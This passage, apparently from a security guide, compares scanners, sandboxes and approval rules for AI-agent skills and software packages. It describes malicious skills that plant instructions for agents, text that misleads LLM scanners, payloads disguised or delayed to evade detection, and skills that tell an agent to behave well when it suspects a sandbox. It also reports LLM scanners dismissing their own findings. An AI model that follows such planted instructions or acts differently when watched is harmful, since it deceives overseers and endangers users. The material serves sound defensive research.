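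Other tests are less encouraging. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) tested a language model that read each skill once. It found only 14 of 44 real malicious skills, though it flagged only 3 of 502 harmless ones. The paper's own method, which also compares each skill's declared behaviour with its actual behaviour, found 28 of the 44. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best outside static scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks.

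Truong-Le and colleagues also tested a system built around a much larger model than the one they used with Cisco's scanner. It caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of 60 harmless ones. When they added the findings of a rule-based scan to its input, false alarms fell to 3, but it caught only 28 malicious skills. The extra findings made the system less likely to label a skill malicious, so adding a stage to a scan does not necessarily improve detection.

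*MALSKILLS* divides the work differently, using a tool that first extracts sensitive operations, such as reading a password file, and links them by the data that passes between them. A language model then judges the connected sequence. The tool caught 92 of the 100 malicious skills and flagged 5 of the 100 harmless ones. Without the model's final judgement, it caught 82 and flagged 49 harmless skills, so on this set the model helped mainly by clearing false alarms. With four other models, the tool caught between 70 and 95 malicious skills and flagged between 5 and 24 harmless ones.

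The researchers then scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. The tool flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, though the registries had not yet confirmed this. Of the 400, 262 came from three registries, including ClawHub, that said they already scanned their skills or checked their security. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the tool missed. Many of the false alarms were skills that install software from a remote address. A reviewer may need to see that software to judge the skill, but it is not in the skill's folder.

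Reading everything with a language model is slow. Chen and colleagues' rule-based scan handled 142 skills a second, and they estimate that a model would handle about one. Truong-Le and colleagues' larger system, running on eight graphics processors, took a median of more than five minutes per skill. Chen and colleagues propose having a model read only the roughly 2 percent of skills that a fast scan flags as doubtful, which would cut model use about fiftyfold.

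In their own results, the file-destroying skills triggered none of the five ratings, so under this plan the model would probably never receive them. One older tool in the *MALSKILLS* test also filtered skills by rules before a model read them, and it caught only 9 of the 100 malicious ones, which *MALSKILLS* attributes to the filter. A registry with hundreds of thousands of skills may have no alternative to filtering, but a team that adds one skill a month can have a model read each one in full.

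### Why better rules are not enough

Scanners often leave some files unread to save time or money. Chen and colleagues scanned 138,133 skills but read only the main instruction file of each, because GitHub limits automated requests. They acknowledge that malicious code usually sits in the accompanying scripts, so the low number of flagged skills is weak evidence that the rest were safe. A scanner should report every file it did not read, and the host should treat those files as unchecked.

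*MALSKILLS* warns that text inside a skill can also mislead a scanner that uses a language model, either by giving it instructions or by offering an innocent reason for a suspicious step. The fourth stage of the scan has a similar weakness, because the skill's author wrote both the description and the code that the scanner compares. The *MALSKILLS* tool reduces the risk by first asking the model only for facts, each tied to particular lines. A host can also check some claims, such as who owns the address in the notes skill, against outside sources. The scanning model should have no tools or credentials, so that an instruction hidden in the file can cause nothing worse than a wrong verdict.

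Other errors come from missing context. The same command to delete a project folder is routine after a test but disastrous if someone still needs the files. Koc and colleagues found that SkillSpector's alerts about data leaving the machine were more common among skills with a clean verdict (1,196) than among suspicious ones (996), because many useful skills send data where the user wants it to go. Worms made of text raise the same difficulty. An instruction to add a paragraph to every document in a project could come from a tool that inserts licence notices or from a worm copying itself.

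Finally, an attacker can run a public scanner on a malicious skill before publishing it and change the skill until it passes. Cisco's scanner and its rules are open, which makes this possible but also lets researchers find its faults and companies inspect it before relying on it. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cloak and Detonate* that the best static scanner's detection rate fell from 99 to 10 percent when payloads were disguised, so their own tool, SkillDetonate, runs skills in a test sandbox. A scanner's high detection rate on old malware may not hold against attackers who have prepared for that scanner.

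Using several scanners makes this preparation harder but adds false alarms. If ClawHub had held back every skill that any of its three scanners flagged, it would have held back 53 percent of the skills in its registry.

### Cohen's proof

Developers can reduce all of these problems, but they cannot build a scanner that is always right. Fred Cohen proved this in his 1984 paper *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments*. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. To prove the limit, he assumed that a perfect scanner exists and then described a program that the scanner must get wrong.

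1. Suppose there is a checker that can examine any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus.
2. Imagine a program, P, that contains this checker and uses it to examine P itself. (A program can obtain its own text, so this is possible.)
3. P then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the answer is "virus", P stops and infects nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", P infects another program.
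4. If the checker answers "virus", P infects nothing, so it is not a virus and the answer is wrong.
5. If the checker answers "not a virus", P infects another program, so it is a virus and the answer is wrong again.
6. The checker has to give one of these answers, and both are wrong. A perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

Alan Turing had used the same kind of argument in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

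Cohen's proof needs only one program that the checker gets wrong, and that program, P, is artificial. The proof therefore can't be used to estimate how many real viruses a scanner will miss. A scanner could detect every worm released so far without contradicting it. The low detection rates in the 2026 tests come from the practical problems, and developers can still improve those rates.

The proof also allows a checker that never passes a virus, provided that it can return "cannot tell" and the host rejects any program that gets this result. If the checker returns "cannot tell" for P, the host never installs P, so it does not matter what P would have done. The host also rejects harmless programs that the checker cannot analyse. A checker that rejects everything would never pass a virus either, so how useful a checker is depends on how many useful programs it can accept.

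Such a checker can accept more files if there are tighter limits on what the files can do. A fairly simple program can confirm, for example, that a safetensors model file contains only a header and numbers. The clinic's build server already applies this idea by rejecting pickle files without trying to work out which are dangerous. A host could likewise reject skills that contain encoded data, files the scanner cannot open, or instructions to download more code later.

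Written instructions have no equally safe format, because their effect depends on which model processes them and what else is in its context. The closest substitute is to accept only instructions that a person has read. On ClawHub, the median instruction file with a clean verdict is about 4,000 characters, or roughly two printed pages. The clinic's developers can read that much before they add a skill, but they cannot read the code of 148 packages, so they need a scanner for those even though it will sometimes be wrong.

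## Running the change in a test sandbox first

A test sandbox is a spare machine where the host runs a change and records what happens before considering installing it where it could do harm. Chen and colleagues' scanner missed every skill that destroyed files, but the missing files would have been easy to notice if somebody had run those skills in a sandbox.

### Preparing the machine

The tester creates the sandbox from a saved image, uses it for one test and deletes it, so nothing that a malicious change leaves behind can affect the next test. The sandbox should contain no real secrets. In *Pack-A-Mal*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a poisoned version of a library for the Solana cryptocurrency, after adding code to steal more files. During the test, the sandbox sent an SSH key, which can give access to other machines, to a server acting as the attacker's. If the key had been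 real, the test would have leaked it.

A sandbox with no credentials in it is a poor test for malware that steals them, because there is nothing to take. Testers therefore plant decoys, such as a cloud key or an npm token that gives no access to anything. A date library, for example, has no reason to read either, but other programs may have one. npm reads the settings file that holds its token whenever it installs something. The sandbox therefore has to record which process read the decoy and where the data went afterwards.

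The sandbox also needs limited network access. Without any connection, many installations fail, and a payload that downloads its harmful part stays inactive. With an open connection, a worm could spread from the sandbox to other people's machines. For this reason, *QUT-DV25* (2025), a dataset of how Python packages behave when they run, comes from isolated sandboxes with controlled networks. A controlled network might let the sandbox reach the company mirror and direct all other traffic to imitation servers. An imitation registry should be especially useful against package worms, because a worm that finds the decoy npm token will try to publish packages with it, and a date library never needs to publish packages.

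Finally, the sandbox needs a recorder that logs system calls, which are the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network address. The recorder works from outside the program under test, so disguising the code does not hide the calls.

Even a scan that never runs the files needs some sandboxing. Datadog Security Labs reports that outsiders found several flaws in its package scanner, GuardDog, that could have let a crafted package read files or run code on the scanning machine. GuardDog now scans packages in a sandbox.

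### Packages: install, import and compare

*Package Analysis*, an open-source system from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), tests packages in large numbers. It monitors registries for new packages and distributes them among a pool of machines. Each machine runs its package inside gVisor, which isolates the code from the machine's operating system. The system records the files each package accesses, the commands it runs and the network addresses it contacts, then loads the results into a public database.

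Vu and colleagues, who built their own tool on top of it, describe three phases in which the sandbox installs the package, imports it into a program and executes it. Install scripts run in the first phase, and code that starts when a program loads the package runs in the second. Nobody has to understand the package or give it a task, so one system can test thousands of packages. The default running time is only 10 seconds.

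The records are particularly useful for updates. If version 2.4.1 of a date library opened no connections and version 2.4.2 reads a token and contacts an unknown server, the change is suspicious even if neither action would be suspicious in another package. OpenSSF tracks behaviour across versions to find previously safe software that has started to act differently.

When OpenSSF announced the project, Brown and Wheeler reported that it had identified more than 200 malicious packages on PyPI and npm in one month. So the method does find real malware, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many malicious packages the system tested and missed.

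The project's current status is unclear. In February 2026, its old working group was still preparing a report on it (Mendoza, 2026, *Create 2026 Q1 SCP Working Group report*). By late June, OpenSSF had archived that group, moved the project to another one and listed the project's status as "TBD". OpenSSF's (2026) automated review from May found 30 code changes in the previous 90 days but no activity on reported issues. It also found 19 known vulnerabilities, which is a concern because the software handles malware, though the review does not establish whether an attacker could exploit them. Developers are evidently still working on the code, but that doesn't mean the public service still tests every new release, so a team should look for a recent result for the exact version it wants. The team can also run the tool on a single package itself.

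### Why a skill needs an agent in the sandbox

Installing a skill only copies a folder, and a harmful instruction in that folder does nothing until an agent follows it. A sandbox test of a skill therefore needs an agent with tools and a task that gives the agent a reason to use the skill.

Truong-Le and colleagues gave this job to Claude Opus 4.8, with a limit of 300 seconds per skill. They told it to try each skill's harmless functions, skip anything that would steal data or run unknown downloads, and note what it skipped and why. This makes the test safer, but it means that some of the evidence is only the agent's own account. The researchers give less weight to a dangerous step that the agent skipped than to one that appears in the system records. If the agent reports that it refused to send passwords, this counts against the skill only if the skill's own files contain an instruction to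 send them.

With the records, the large model that judged the skills caught 63 of the 80 malicious ones instead of 54, and flagged 5 of the 60 harmless ones instead of 21. Without the records, the static scan's findings had made the model too cautious. Combined with the records, they raised the number caught to 68 and added no false alarms.

*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes SandyClaw, Permiso Security's commercial sandbox for skills. SandyClaw records the model's actions, file writes, network requests and attempts to read environment variables. It also decrypts traffic inside the sandbox so that a tester can see what the skill sends out.

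### SkillDetonate, step by step

SkillDetonate, the tool that Ji and colleagues built after their disguised payloads had passed static scanners, lets the agent act and judges the result by system calls. Its agent is the open-source program opencode with a DeepSeek model. A test goes as follows:

1. The agent starts in a disposable container and begins to use the skill.
2. Every request for a file passes through a layer that the tool controls. The skill's own files open normally. A file on a list of sensitive files, such as one holding SSH keys, returns a marker like `#data7` in place of its contents. All other files outside the skill appear not to exist.
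3. If the skill creates a new instruction file in its own folder during the run, the tool gives that file to the same agent session to carry out. A skill can therefore not escape the test by unpacking its real instructions later.
4. The tool follows the markers. Once a program has read a marked file, every file it writes counts as marked too, even if the program has compressed or encrypted the data. The agent itself sees only `#data7`, so if that text later turns up in one of its commands, the value must have come from the sensitive file.
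5. The tool applies two rules. Marked data may go only to approved addresses, and the skill may write only to approved folders. It also reports programs that the skill installs or runs from an untrusted source.

SkillDetonate could distinguish the clinic's meeting-notes skill from the malicious copy that differs only in where it sends the login token. The developers would list the token file as sensitive and the notes service as an approved address. The original would then pass, and the copy would fail as soon as it sent the marker that stands in for the token to another server. The test depends on the developers knowing the right address. It would also end early, because the notes service would reject the marker as a login, so the record would not show what the skill does with the notes.

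The second rule may help against worms made of text. The tool would flag a skill that adds a paragraph to every document in a project, because the skill is writing outside its own folder. It would flag a skill that inserts licence notices for the same reason. If the developers had approved the project folder, it would probably flag neither.

### How well SkillDetonate did

Ji and colleagues tested it on 150 malicious skills made for research, in three forms: as written, with the payload disguised, and packed so that the real content appears only during use. They also used 622 malicious skills found in the wild. For comparison, they ran Cisco's scanner and asked the same agent and model directly whether each skill was malicious.

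| | Cisco's scanner | Model asked for a verdict | SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, as written | 64% | 55% | 98% |
| Research skills, disguised | 5% | 52% | 97% |
| Research skills, packed | 24% | 79% | 95% |
| Real skills, as written | 99% | 84% | 88% |
| Real skills, average of the three forms | 39% | 73% | 87% |
| Harmless items flagged | 11% | 14% | 2% |
| Time per skill | 21 s | 38 s | 153 s |
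| Language-model tokens per skill | 5,600 | 2,600 | 14,100 |

The reported 97 percent detection rate is the average of the first three rows. Detection fell to 89 percent on a disguise that other researchers had developed and that the tool was not designed to resist. The 2 percent false-positive rate comes from three alarms among 150 harmless items, apparently 50 skills in three forms each, so the true rate could easily be a few points higher.

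The result for real skills needs a larger correction. The researchers started with 703 skills and excluded 81 whose effects they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. They attribute these failures to engineering problems, but a host that relied on the tool would also encounter such skills. If all 81 count as misses, the detection rate falls to about 77 percent.

The static scanner detected 99 percent of the real, undisguised malicious skills, and SkillDetonate detected 88 percent. All of these skills are publicly known malware, which makes them easier for a scanner to detect. Scanning is still worthwhile when a skill will also be run in a sandbox, because it takes seconds and can find instructions that the agent in the sandbox never follows.

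The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Without them, the tool still caught 96 percent of the research skills but flagged 16 percent of the harmless items, because it could no longer distinguish reading a secret from stealing one. Without the step that returns new instruction files to the agent, detection of the packed skills fell from 95 to 30 percent.

At two and a half minutes per skill, the testing time hardly matters to a team that adds one skill a month. One machine would need about four months to test the 67,453 skills that ClawHub had in May 2026, and a hundred machines could test them in a little over a day.

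Most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed went undetected because the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. Others needed a working server, an access key or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 15-minute time limit. A skill whose instructions a careful agent ignores looks harmless in the sandbox, but may do damage when a more obedient model uses it. A team should at least test the skill with the model that will use it, and repeat the test when changing models. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to carry out every instruction it finds, including those a normal agent would reject.

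A skill can try to detect that it is being tested. Ordinary malware has long looked for signs of a sandbox, and a skill can simply include instructions for the agent to consider whether it is in one and to behave well if so.

### Ten minutes against two days

A test shows what a change did in one run, on one machine, for a limited time. Suppose a new release of the clinic's date library contains a payload that waits 48 hours after a program first loads the library. If the sandbox installs the release, loads it and watches for ten minutes, the test will end long before the payload runs and will record only normal date formatting. Repeating the test a hundred times would not reveal the payload either, because the wait starts again on each fresh machine.

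Short tests are reasonable for most malware. *Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) measured how malware behaves over time in sandboxes and found that 98 percent of the code observed running had appeared within two minutes. That figure cannot include code that stayed inactive throughout the study, and an attacker who expects a test has a reason to write such code.

A delay may hide only part of an attack. SANDWORM_MODE delayed only its second stage, so a ten-minute test with good decoys could have caught its first thefts. A package that contains no harmful code yet is harder to catch. Sonatype (2026) classified 16 percent of the open-source malware it saw in the first quarter of 2026, about 3,500 cases, as preparing the way for a later payload. If the attacker's server does not deliver that payload during the test, the sandbox may record little.

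### What better tests cost

Testers can run a change for longer, set the clock to a different time, use different machines or repeat the test. Each method works against different payloads. The table compares the methods on four hypothetical payloads that a single ten-minute test would probably miss.

| What the payload needs | Three-day run | Clock moved ahead three days | Several different machines | Ten repeats |
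|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days to pass | Finds it | Often finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A file that only some machines have | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if one machine has the file | Misses it |
| A command from the attacker's server | Finds it only if the command comes in time | Misses it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| An agent that obeys it one time in five | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | May find it with another model | Finds it 89% of the time |

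The simplest remedy is to run the test for longer, which can take a small team little extra time or hardware. The clinic could install its whole website with the new release in one sandbox and leave it running for three days. The developers already wait seven days before using new releases, so the test would not delay them, although the mirror would have to give the sandbox early access. But a registry that received 10,000 releases a day would need about 70 machines for ten-minute tests and 30,000 for three-day tests.

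Moving the clock takes much less time than waiting out the delay. The tester sets the date forward during the run, or makes the system's "wait" function return at once, so that enough time seems to have passed for the payload to run. Deep Instinct's *Malware Evasion Techniques Part 3* says that some sandboxes already change the waiting functions and that some malware now checks for the change. A false date can also make harmless programs fail, for example by making a short-lived login token appear to have expired, and the tester then has to work out which failures the clock caused.

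To vary the machines, testers have to decide what a payload might be looking for. One simple variation is to set up a second sandbox as a build server, since SANDWORM_MODE did not delay its second stage on build servers. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fits the machine to each skill. The tool reads the skill's files for behaviour that its stated purpose doesn't require, then adds a decoy of the file or credential that this behaviour seems to need. It runs the same task four times, with and without the skill and with and without the decoy. If the agent does something only when the skill is present, the skill probably caused it.

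According to its own text, one skill in their tests, for example, would ask the user before deleting temporary files. The tool put decoy files in the folder and gave no permission. The files disappeared only when the skill was installed. A language model that had only read the skill had concluded that it would ask first.

On two mixed collections of malicious and harmless skills, Li and colleagues' tool caught about 95 percent of the malicious skills and flagged about 3 percent of the harmless ones. When it ran skills without first reading their files for clues, it caught only 8 percent of the malicious skills in one collection and 4 percent in the other. Most figures in that comparison are round, which suggests small samples, but the drop is too large to be chance.

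Li and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with SkillDetonate's 87 percent, since both groups drew on the same public collection of malicious skills, MalSkillBench. Li and colleagues counted only harm that the skill completed during the test, and their unguided tasks rarely met the conditions that trigger the payloads. Ji and colleagues had also left out the skills they could not get to work. The two results suggest that the choice of task and environment matters at least as much as the recording.

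Fitting the environment to the skill takes a lot of time and compute. Li and colleagues' tool took about two minutes and 195,000 tokens per skill in the highest of their three measurements, roughly 14 times as many tokens as SkillDetonate used. The tool returns "unresolved" when it could not reach the behaviour it set out to test, which is more useful to a host than a clean result from a test that never reached that behaviour.

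Repeating a test helps because an agent's behavior can vary by chance from run to run. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction in one run out of five, a single test misses it 80 percent of the time, five tests miss it 33 percent and ten miss it 11 percent. Ten runs of SkillDetonate would take about 25 minutes, but they would also cause more false alarms. If each run wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless skills, ten runs would flag up to 18 percent of them at least once, though the real figure would probably be lower because the same skill tends to cause the same alarm each time.

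## Deciding to install, hold or reject

By this stage a host may have a change's age, hash and origin, any scanner alarms it set off, and a record of what it did in a sandbox. An alarm does not settle whether to install, hold or reject the change. The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common malicious items are at the change's source, which none of these checks measures.

### Rare malware, many false alarms

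Several later studies rely on the count of malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index skills kept on GitHub. Pattern rules and a language model flagged 4,287 with suspicious code or instructions. The researchers ran each of these for up to a minute in an isolated container with decoy credentials, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two of the researchers then independently examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

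That is 0.16 percent of the collection, or about 160 skills in 100,000. Suppose a host uses SkillDetonate to test 100,000 skills from such a collection. Ji and colleagues reported that SkillDetonate had a detection rate of 97 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 155 | 5 | 160 |
| Harmless | 1,997 | 97,843 | 99,840 |
| Total | 2,152 | 97,848 | 100,000 |

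Only about 7 percent of the alarms are real. The tool is rarely wrong about any one harmless skill, but there are more than 600 harmless skills for each malicious one. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

A clean result is more useful than an alarm here. It lowers the probability that a skill is malicious from about 1 in 630 to about 1 in 20,000.

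Whether the false alarms matter depends on how many skills someone tests. A registry would need about 540 hours of human work to review the 2,152 alarms at 15 minutes each. The clinic's developers add one skill a month, so they would see a false alarm about once every four years and could easily investigate it.

### What moves the 7 percent

Liu and colleagues call their 157 cases a lower bound. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and a one-minute test is too short to catch a delayed payload. When the researchers reviewed a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed, 1.9 percent were attacks the test had missed. Another 93.2 percent contained triggers that had not activated in time. The study does not establish how many of those were malicious, so the true share could be slightly or much higher. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports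 76 confirmed malicious skills, which is also a lower bound because its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

The count may also be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, re-examined the same 157 skills and found clear intent to harm the user in only 95. They judged 34 harmless and the other 28 risky or unclear.

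The share of malicious skills also changes with time and place. One publisher was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills, so a single attacker can double the rate. Koc and colleagues cite an audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12 percent, during a campaign on ClawHub in early 2026.

The detection and false-positive rates come from other test sets and may not hold for a registry. SkillFortify, a scanner that flagged half of the harmless skills in an outside test, had raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills that its developers generated for their own test. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) acknowledges that real skills would be a harder test. A test can also overstate the false-positive rate. At the 5 percent rate from its test, the *MALSKILLS* tool of Wang and colleagues would have raised about 7,500 false alarms on the seven registries.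 It raised 220, a rate of about 0.15 percent, perhaps because the popular skills in the test do more with files and credentials than the average skill.

The table changes the prevalence or the error rates and keeps everything else as in the first calculation.

| What changes | New value | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 7% |
| Only the 95 skills with clear intent count as malicious | 0.10% malicious | 4% |
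| The missed attacks count too | 0.24% malicious | 10% |
| Every candidate with an inactive trigger counts as well | 4.2% malicious | 68% |
| The skills come from ClawHub during the campaign | 12% malicious | 87% |
| The tool detects less | 77% detected | 6% |
| The tool has the rates of the best scanner that Yang and colleagues tested | 93% detected, 6.3% false positives | 2% |
| The tool raises as few false alarms as *MALSKILLS* did on real registries | 0.15% false positives | 51% |

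A lower detection rate makes a clean result less reliable. At 77 percent detection, about 1 in 2,700 of the skills that pass would be malicious, instead of 1 in 20,000. The share of flagged skills that are malicious would hardly change.

A scanner's published precision, the share of its alarms that were real in a test, is a poor guide for a host, where malicious skills may be much rarer. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), half of the skills tested were malicious. The strongest scanner caught 98.4 percent of them and flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones, so four out of five alarms were real. If only 0.16 percent of skills were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

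### What a second scanner adds

Suppose that scanners A and B each catch 90 of 100 malicious skills. If their misses are independent, meaning that A's failure on a skill makes B's failure no more likely, only about one skill will get past both (10 percent of 10 percent). But if 8 of the 100 skills hide their payload in a type of file that neither scanner opens, all 8 could get past both.

| Of 100 malicious skills | Independent misses | Shared misses |
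|---|---|---|
| Both scanners flag | 81 | 88 |
| Only A flags | 9 | 2 |
| Only B flags | 9 | 2 |
| Neither flags | 1 | 8 |

Adding scanner B finds nine more malicious skills if the two scanners' misses are independent, but two if they share misses. B adds the same number of false alarms in both cases. If each scanner wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless skills, and they flag different ones, the number of false alarms roughly doubles. In the registry of 100,000 skills, B would then add about 2,000 false alarms and find 14 more malicious skills with independent misses, or 3 more with shared misses.

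A host cannot tell from the scanners' results which column it is in, because it never sees the bottom row. The scanners agree more often in the column where they miss more. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves more generally that agreement between screeners does not show they are correct, and that overlap in what they find cannot rule out items that all of them miss. Little overlap does reveal a problem, because each screener is then missing much of what the others find.

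*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives real figures for ClawHub's three scanners. Two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and the researchers weighted these judgements to represent a pool of 276 skills. Individually, the scanners caught 61, 25 and 22 percent of the skills that the reviewers considered worth a closer look. If the scanners' misses were independent, 23 percent of those skills would have got past all three, but the published rates imply that about 35 percent did. The reviewers also flagged skills for privacy and financial concerns, so these figures show how much the misses overlap but don't measure how much malware got through.

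A host can also wait for two checks to raise an alarm before it acts, which reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Anthropic's classifier for approving actions in Claude Code works this way, with a fast model that flags anything doubtful and a slower pass that rechecks only what was flagged. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second pass cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent, in a small set of 52 real cases.

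False alarms overlap as well. If two tools with SkillDetonate's rates made independent errors, 79 percent of the alarms they both raised would be real. If half of each tool's false alarms fell on the same skills, that share would drop to 13 percent. Such overlap is likely, because scanners tend to wrongly flag the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues traced 36 percent of the false findings they examined to access to credentials or local settings, which also triggers alarms for the clinic's notes skill.

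A second check is most useful when it examines different evidence from the first. If a scanner skips a file without opening it, a sandbox may show what the file does, and an attestation may show that an unexpected workflow released it. Another scanner that skips the same file adds very little.

### Three outcomes

Most alarms on a typical registry are false, so a host that rejects every flagged item will reject too many safe ones, but ignoring the alarms would make scanning useless. The host can avoid both errors by holding a flagged item until somebody has resolved the doubt.

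| Outcome | Evidence it needs | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Install | The version is fixed, old enough and from the expected source. The checks covered every file, every alarm has an explanation, and the access fits the purpose. | The meeting-notes skill, once a developer has confirmed that the notes service owns the address that receives the token |
| Hold | An alarm has no explanation yet, a file remains unread, the origin has changed, or a test did not reach the behaviour it was meant to examine. | A date library whose new attestation names a different repository |
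| Reject | There is direct evidence of harm or tampering, such as known malware, a decoy credential sent to an unapproved address, an instruction to hide an action from the user, or a wrong hash. | The copy of the notes skill that sends the token elsewhere |

A held item stays off the machine. Each hold needs a specific question, a person who will answer it and a deadline. If nobody answers in time, the host should reject the item, because otherwise people will learn to clear old holds without reading them.

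Files that the checks could not read belong under "hold". Scanners currently raise false alarms about some of these files and miss payloads in others. Cisco's scanner has a rule that treats incomplete coverage as a serious finding, which is enough to block a harmless skill. When it used a language model, it also skipped instruction files that were too long for the model. Yang and colleagues found that this explained 39 of the 66 cases in which it missed a payload entirely. They recommend treating a gap in the inspection as uncertainty. Xiong and Zhang likewise advise registries to keep unreadable items in a separate queue, marked as unresolved rather than clean.

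Whoever handles the hold can ask the author for a readable version, delete the file if the skill works without it, or rebuild a compiled file from its source. A sandbox run adds evidence but does not replace reading the file. If the file is still unreadable, the clinic should reject the skill. It can probably find another or have its own agent write one.

The rule also has to stop a language model from downgrading or dismissing its own findings. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, scanners that used a model had usually detected the payload in the malicious skills they let through, but then rated the finding as minor or dismissed it. This accounted for between 64 and 90 percent of the misses, depending on the scanner. The scanner skill-vetter passed some skills because the harmful instruction came without any code. In 19 cases it advised the user to fix a dangerous step before installing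 the skill, but did not block the installation. Under the three-way rule, any such finding leads at least to a hold.

The host should also hold an installation when repeated scans give different verdicts. Yang and colleagues ran four model-based scanners three times each on the skills in Liu and colleagues' collection. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64 percent of the skills and skill-vetter on 33 percent, although the overall accuracy of both stayed fairly steady. These skills are unusually hard to judge because even the harmless ones had once looked malicious to experts.

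### Who makes the decision

The agent requesting an installation should not approve it, because the agent may already have read an attacker's arguments for it. The agent can collect the findings and propose an outcome.

A separate model can assess the request without reading those arguments. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. This protects it from most misleading text, but it also means the classifier assesses an install command without inspecting the package. By default, it allows the agent to install any package that the project's manifest already lists, so it would not detect a poisoned new release of one of them. The waiting period and the scans have to catch such releases.

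Most coding agents have traditionally left the decision to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

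Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Both are reasons to expect a smaller gap in practice, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of them, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. A tired user who clicks through prompts is therefore a weak backup for a model.

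People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Some of these rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. A host could ask the clinic's developer one question about the notes skill, such as whether the notes service owns a certain address, instead of asking permission for every command.

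Careless approval may also weaken npm 12's block on install scripts. Security researcher Paul McCarty, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, expects many developers to approve the scripts blindly, since they mainly want the build to finish.

A central team can examine an item once for everyone and turn its decision into a rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rules that deny an action or require a prompt apply before the classifier, so the model cannot override them. But a central team is slower than a model, and its mistakes reach every machine in the organisation.

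Fixed rules can handle hash mismatches and known malware, a separate model can sort the remaining alarms, and a person who is not in the middle of another task can decide whether held installs go ahead. On a build server, a hold should stop the build.

### Better scanners or curated collections

Some researchers expect better scanners to solve much of the problem. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found. With GPT-5.4 on one test set, false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 of 150 harmless skills, and misses fell from about 11 to 6 of 150 malicious ones. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) attributes many of other scanners' misses to quick filters that can declare a skill safe before a model has read it. The paper's scanner collects every possible problem before checking any, and no early step can clear a skill. In its developers' test of five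 scanners, it caught the most problems.

The improved scanners still miss some unfamiliar attacks. On a benchmark that Yang and colleagues had not used to find the errors, the rewritten skill-vetter missed between 32 and 114 of 154 malicious skills, depending on which model ran it.

*The sorry state of skill distribution*, from the security company Trail of Bits, instead advises organisations to keep a curated collection of skills for their staff and agents, pin the skills' versions, control who may add or update anything, and not leave decisions about safety to an automated tool. A collection drawn from publishers the team knows should contain a smaller share of malicious skills than a public registry. The team also has far fewer skills to examine, so it has time to investigate every alarm.

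A curated collection doesn't have to cover a whole registry, so it can work even for one growing as fast as ClawHub, which doubled in three months in spring 2026. Xiong and Zhang found that 1 percent of ClawHub's skills, about 650, accounted for 21 percent of its downloads. Reviewing those at half an hour each would take about 325 hours, which is feasible for a large company or a group of smaller ones. The other downloads are spread over tens of thousands of skills, and people who need one of those will be tempted to bypass the collection unless they can request a review and get a quick answer.

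A curated collection also becomes a target, because an attacker who can write to it reaches people who have stopped checking what it contains. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers will turn to companies' private repositories as the public registries close off easier routes.

A public registry has to scan the skills it hosts, and better scanners will directly reduce the harm. A team that chooses its own skills should curate them and use scanners to decide what to hold. The clinic can do this with a folder of perhaps a dozen skills in its own repository, where a change takes effect only after the second developer reads it.

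## Installing with limited permissions

Suppose an attacker has poisoned the clinic's date library and the release has passed every check. It is eight days old, its attestation is valid, the scanner flagged nothing, and nothing unusual happened in the test sandbox. How much damage it does depends on when the attacker's code runs and what it can reach then.

### Install scripts need approval

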